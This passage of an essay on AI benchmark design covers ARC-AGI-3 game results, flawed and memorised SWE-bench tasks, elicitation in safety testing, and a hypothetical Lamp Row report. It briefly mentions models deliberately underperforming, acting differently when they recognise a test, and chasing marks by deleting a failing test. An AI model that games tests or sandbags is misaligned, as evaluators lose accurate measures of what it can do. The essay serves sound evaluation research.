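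The three common failures were missing the general rule behind an effect, mistaking the game for a familiar one, and finishing a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 failed in the first way in the game cd82. It had noticed by its fourth step that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. But it never worked out that, to copy a pattern shown in the corner, it should turn the container the right way before dipping it.

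Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using a false theory that clicking teleported its character. The level happened to be forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

ARC Prize concluded that Opus settled too firmly on wrong theories, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In the game ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly described how movements were mirrored, but then suggested the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

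OpenAI's experiment casts doubt on the diagnosis that GPT-5.5 can't commit to a theory. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to keep coming up with new theories, which would look very much like an inability to commit to one. The researchers who tested GPT-5.6 Sol say ARC Prize's analysis prompted them to look at the harness. Nobody has published a rerun of GPT-5.5 with its reasoning preserved, so we can't tell how much of its low score (0.43%) is due to poor memory and how much to poor judgement.

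The diagnosis of Opus 4.7 is more convincing. In cd82, the model made its two key observations only two steps apart, when both were still in the history it could see. In ka59, it held on to a theory for too long, which doesn't suggest forgetting. It might have corrected itself sooner if it had remembered why it first believed the theory, but old messages dropping out of the record can't be the main explanation.

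ARC Prize now reports that the strongest models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

*ARC-AGI-3* attributed the low launch scores partly to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning efficiently under uncertainty. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% on unpublished games with only its own notes to rely on. The early models probably did have these weaknesses, since their successors play much better with a minimal harness. But the launch scores exaggerated these weaknesses, because forgetting and the squared formula also lowered the scores.

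The source of the new ability is harder to identify. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that a developer could raise a model's score by training it on large numbers of artificial games of the same kind, and outsiders can't check whether this happened. Battleday and colleagues suspect that models now do well at many short games because companies train them in a vast range of interactive environments, some of which resemble the tests. On Chollet's definition, such practice makes a score weaker evidence of intelligence, even if the model has never seen the particular game.

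## What capability benchmarks should tell the systems they test

Missing information can also ruin scores on tests that aren't games. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether language models can fix real software bugs. Many of its tasks had hidden requirements, although its designers never meant it to test discovery. AI companies routinely quoted scores on a cleaned-up version when they released new models.

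### Correct repairs that failed

Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 public software projects written in Python. Someone had reported a fault, and a programmer had fixed it and written tests for the fix. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the programmer's tests succeed and everything that worked before still works.

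Programmers write such tests to check their own repair, but a different repair can be just as good. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. A model might reasonably make the setting work. But the project's programmers had decided to retire it, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they settled on in a discussion the model can't see. Even a model that thought of adding a warning would almost certainly fail.

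In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid repair. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other reasons, and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. These percentages probably overstate how many tasks were flawed, because three people checked each task and one serious complaint was enough to exclude it. If each checker independently objected to one sound task in ten, about 27% of the sound tasks would be excluded.

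OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original tasks and 33.2% on the cleaned set. The cleaned set had fewer long tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if some of the original tasks had been impossible.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working repair that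 uses another name fails before the tests run. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the task described only one.

About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. If all of them were impossible, no model could score above 84%, and 80.9% would be close to perfect. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these needed an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly when the option was added to the software. OpenAI also prompted models from three companies, including its own, and each reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions.

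If a prompt leaves out a requirement, a model may still know it from training, as it may know the rules of chess. Such a task favours a model that has seen the answer over one that programs better but hasn't seen it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which adds a list of requirements to each task. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described an audit of 100 of its tasks, made with Claude's help. Many of the lists went far beyond what the tests check and revealed details of the original fix, leaving the model less to work out. Some tests were also too lenient. One task requires the model to let people register without an email address, but every test supplies one, so the tests never check that change.

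OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. By then, the best model had scored 80.3% on the public tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score only 70%, so this one must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain some of those passes, and memory or lucky guesses may explain others.

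### The case for leaving requirements unstated

Programmers rarely get complete instructions at work. A colleague who reports a bug won't add that the fix needs documentation and tests and should follow the project's usual layout. A programmer who has to be told this every time is less useful than one who finds it out. A benchmark that states every requirement therefore tests an easier job than the real one.

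METR's *Research Update* (2025) supports this argument. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large software projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' own programmers. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish one of these four, while an average task had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours.

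The model could have discovered most of what it got wrong here. METR checked that the tasks needed no private information, and both projects are well documented, so the neighbouring files would have shown the model what good documentation looked like. But it could not have found the name "get_annotation" that way. The reviewers of SWE-bench Pro similarly distinguished ambiguity that a programmer can resolve by studying nearby code from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. In games, a player can learn what unlabelled buttons do by pressing them, but could not reasonably infer *en passant*. A tester who wants to know how a model would do at work can fairly leave out a project's conventions, but not an arbitrary name.

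METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 submissions from models released in 2024 and 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have turned down roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency. (They accepted only 68% of the human repairs that their projects really had adopted.)

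METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. A human contributor usually gets comments and another try, whereas the models had one attempt. METR thinks better prompts would probably fix many of the problems.

For METR, maintainers also looked at submissions that had failed the hidden tests on 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected repair in only one task. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be most common. OpenAI also asked whether the tests could reject a correct repair, while METR asked whether they had rejected one that a maintainer would accept. A repair can fail because of an unfair test and still be too untidy to use, so METR would not count it as wrongly rejected.

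None of these tests let the model ask questions, as a sensible programmer would when given a vague request. A tester could allow questions and record how many the model needs. A model that asked whether to repair the "copy" setting or retire it would be showing good judgement, but SWE-bench has no way to credit the question. Answering is the difficult part, because the tester has to give every model the same answers and decide how much to reveal to a model that simply asks for the solution.

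### When a low score counts as good news

Withholding information that a model needs usually makes the model look weaker than it is. This is unfair to the developer in a ranking, and it can be dangerous in a safety test, because people take a low score as a sign that the model can't do much harm. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its measures of whether a model could act with worrying independence, and the impossible tasks made its models look safer.

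Suppose a company adds extra safeguards to any model that completes at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 60% of them when it has the target software's version number, and almost none when it doesn't. The tester leaves the version out of the prompt, and the model infers it a quarter of the time. It scores about 0.25 × 60%, or 15%, so the company releases it without the safeguards. An attacker who knows the version can include it in the prompt and succeed 60% of the time.

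Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the AI Security Institute, includes methods such as better prompts, outside tools, and choosing the best of several answers. The institute, which tests models for the UK government, cites research in which such methods helped as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Harnesses also matter in coding tests. GPT-4's score on an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one.

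The institute also considers who might misuse a model, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in what they know and can afford. A safety test should therefore give the model at least the information that whoever might misuse it would have.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice must use state-of-the-art elicitation, minimize the risk of underestimating a model, and match what potential misusers could do.

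Government evaluators from nine countries and the EU published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It says that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. It also warns that repeatedly improving a prompt on the same questions inflates the score, so it recommends refining the prompt on one set of questions and reporting results on another. The document does not formally cover tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as games, but it says that many of its practices apply to them.

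A score can be inaccurate even when the model has full information. The model may deliberately underperform, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Lenient grading and remembered answers can also make a model look more capable than it is, as they did on the SWE-bench tasks.

### What to state, and what it costs

Bean and colleagues end their review of benchmarks with a checklist. Designers should define the ability they want to measure, measure only that ability, and test any parts it has separately. They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to measure reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build the calculator into the benchmark so that scores don't depend on whether a tester provides one. Similarly, a rule card lets a game measure planning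 without also testing whether a system knows or can work out the rules.

Six rules follow for tests that might withhold information.

1. **Name the ability claimed.** This decides what counts as help. A tester who wants to measure planning should explain the rules, and one who wants to measure discovery should hide them. The cost is a more modest headline, since "finds the rules of short text games" sounds less impressive than "intelligence".

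2. **Run told and untold conditions.** Gemini 3.1 Pro's 18 wins on DiG-bench would have been easy to misread without the 69 it got when it knew the rules. A second condition doubles the number of runs. It also requires a second group of people, because nobody can forget the rules and start again.

3. **List what was withheld.** Readers need to know whether a player lacked the legal moves, the effects of moves, the goal or the scoring. The list can name these categories without giving away the answers. It is cheap for a game that the designers wrote themselves. For tasks collected from elsewhere it is expensive, because someone has to compare every test with every description, and OpenAI's 93 programmers still missed many problems.

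4. **State the scoring, unless inferring it is the point.** Otherwise a low score may only mean that the player had different priorities, as in ARC-AGI-3. The danger of stating the scoring is that a model will chase marks, for example by deleting a test that it fails. Testers can reduce this risk by describing the standard and keeping the tests themselves private.

5. **Give people and models the same information and memory.** Lampinen's study and the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness both show how far unequal conditions can distort a comparison. Perfect equality is out of reach, and even careful testers slip. Battleday and colleagues let people and models see the full history of a game, but they ran GPT-5.5 through a service that offered only about a quarter of its normal working memory, so it lost the early moves of some games. A tester who can afford it should report one common set-up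 and one suited to each model, as ARC Prize now does.

6. **Check that the rules can be discovered.** The simplest check is to see whether people can find them. One success in a group may be luck, so the share who succeed is more informative, and so is asking players to explain the game afterwards, as the DiG-bench researchers did. This uses up new volunteers for every game. It also excludes rules that a machine could find and people can't, although a designer can sometimes show by calculation that the available moves are enough to rule out every alternative.

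The name in the first rule also needs testing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks for the same capability often agreed no better than two for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agreed better than benchmarks for the same capability. A designer who claims to measure discovery should therefore check that the test ranks models differently from a planning test in the same format. That takes a second benchmark and results from many models, which a small team may not be able to afford.

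### A sample report

Lamp Row is a hypothetical text game with twelve lamps and twelve keys. Each key switches its own lamp and the lamps next to it, and a player completes a level by lighting all twelve. At the start of level 1, only the first three lamps are dark, so pressing key 2 completes the level. The fifth and last level needs at least six presses. A report on the game could begin by describing the set-up.

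| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability claimed | Discovering what the actions do and what the goal is in one short text game |
| Told to every player | There are five levels, twelve keys and 60 presses per level |
| Withheld in the untold condition | What the keys do and what completes a level |
| Scoring, told to every player | Finishing all five levels counts as a win, and saving presses earns nothing |
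| Memory | Everyone sees the full history, people may take notes, and the model keeps its reasoning |
| Check on luck | A program that pressed keys at random never won in 10,000 attempts |

Next come the results, which are also invented. Each person plays once, and the model starts every run with no memory of earlier ones.

| Player | Told about | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Keys and goal | 36 of 40 | 77% to 96% |
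| People | Neither | 24 of 40 | 45% to 74% |
| Model | Keys and goal | 38 of 40 | 83% to 99% |
| Model | Goal only | 35 of 40 | 74% to 95% |
| Model | Keys only | 17 of 40 | 29% to 58% |
| Model | Neither | 14 of 40 | 22% to 50% |

Most people win without an explanation, so the game must contain enough clues to work out how to play. The model plays about as well as people when given the rules, but worse without them. Its main difficulty is working out the goal. Telling it the goal raises its wins from 14 to 35, while telling it what the keys do raises them only to 17, an increase that could be due to chance.

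After each run, the tester asked the player to explain the game. In the 40 runs that the model started without knowing the keys or the goal, it explained both correctly 17 times, and won 12 of those 17 runs. It also won two of the other 23. Its most common mistake was to think the row had to be symmetrical, which is true of a fully lit row but also of many others.

The model therefore found the rules in about 43% of these runs. Dividing its win rate with hidden rules by its win rate with known rules, as for Gemini on DiG-bench, would have given 37%. This estimate is a little low because the model won 71% of the runs in which it discovered the rules, compared with 95% when it knew them from the start.

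The model's four conditions take 160 runs per game. At $200 each, the limit Battleday and colleagues set for most of their runs, those could cost up to $32,000. With 70 games, a tester would do better to run each game once or twice in every condition and average the results across games. The average would also be a better measure of discovery in general, which nobody can judge from Lamp Row alone.

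A researcher who wants to know how well the model copes with an unfamiliar game should quote the 35% and compare it with the 60% for people. But if the game stood for something harmful, a safety team should start from the 95%, because anyone who wanted the model to succeed would tell it the rules.
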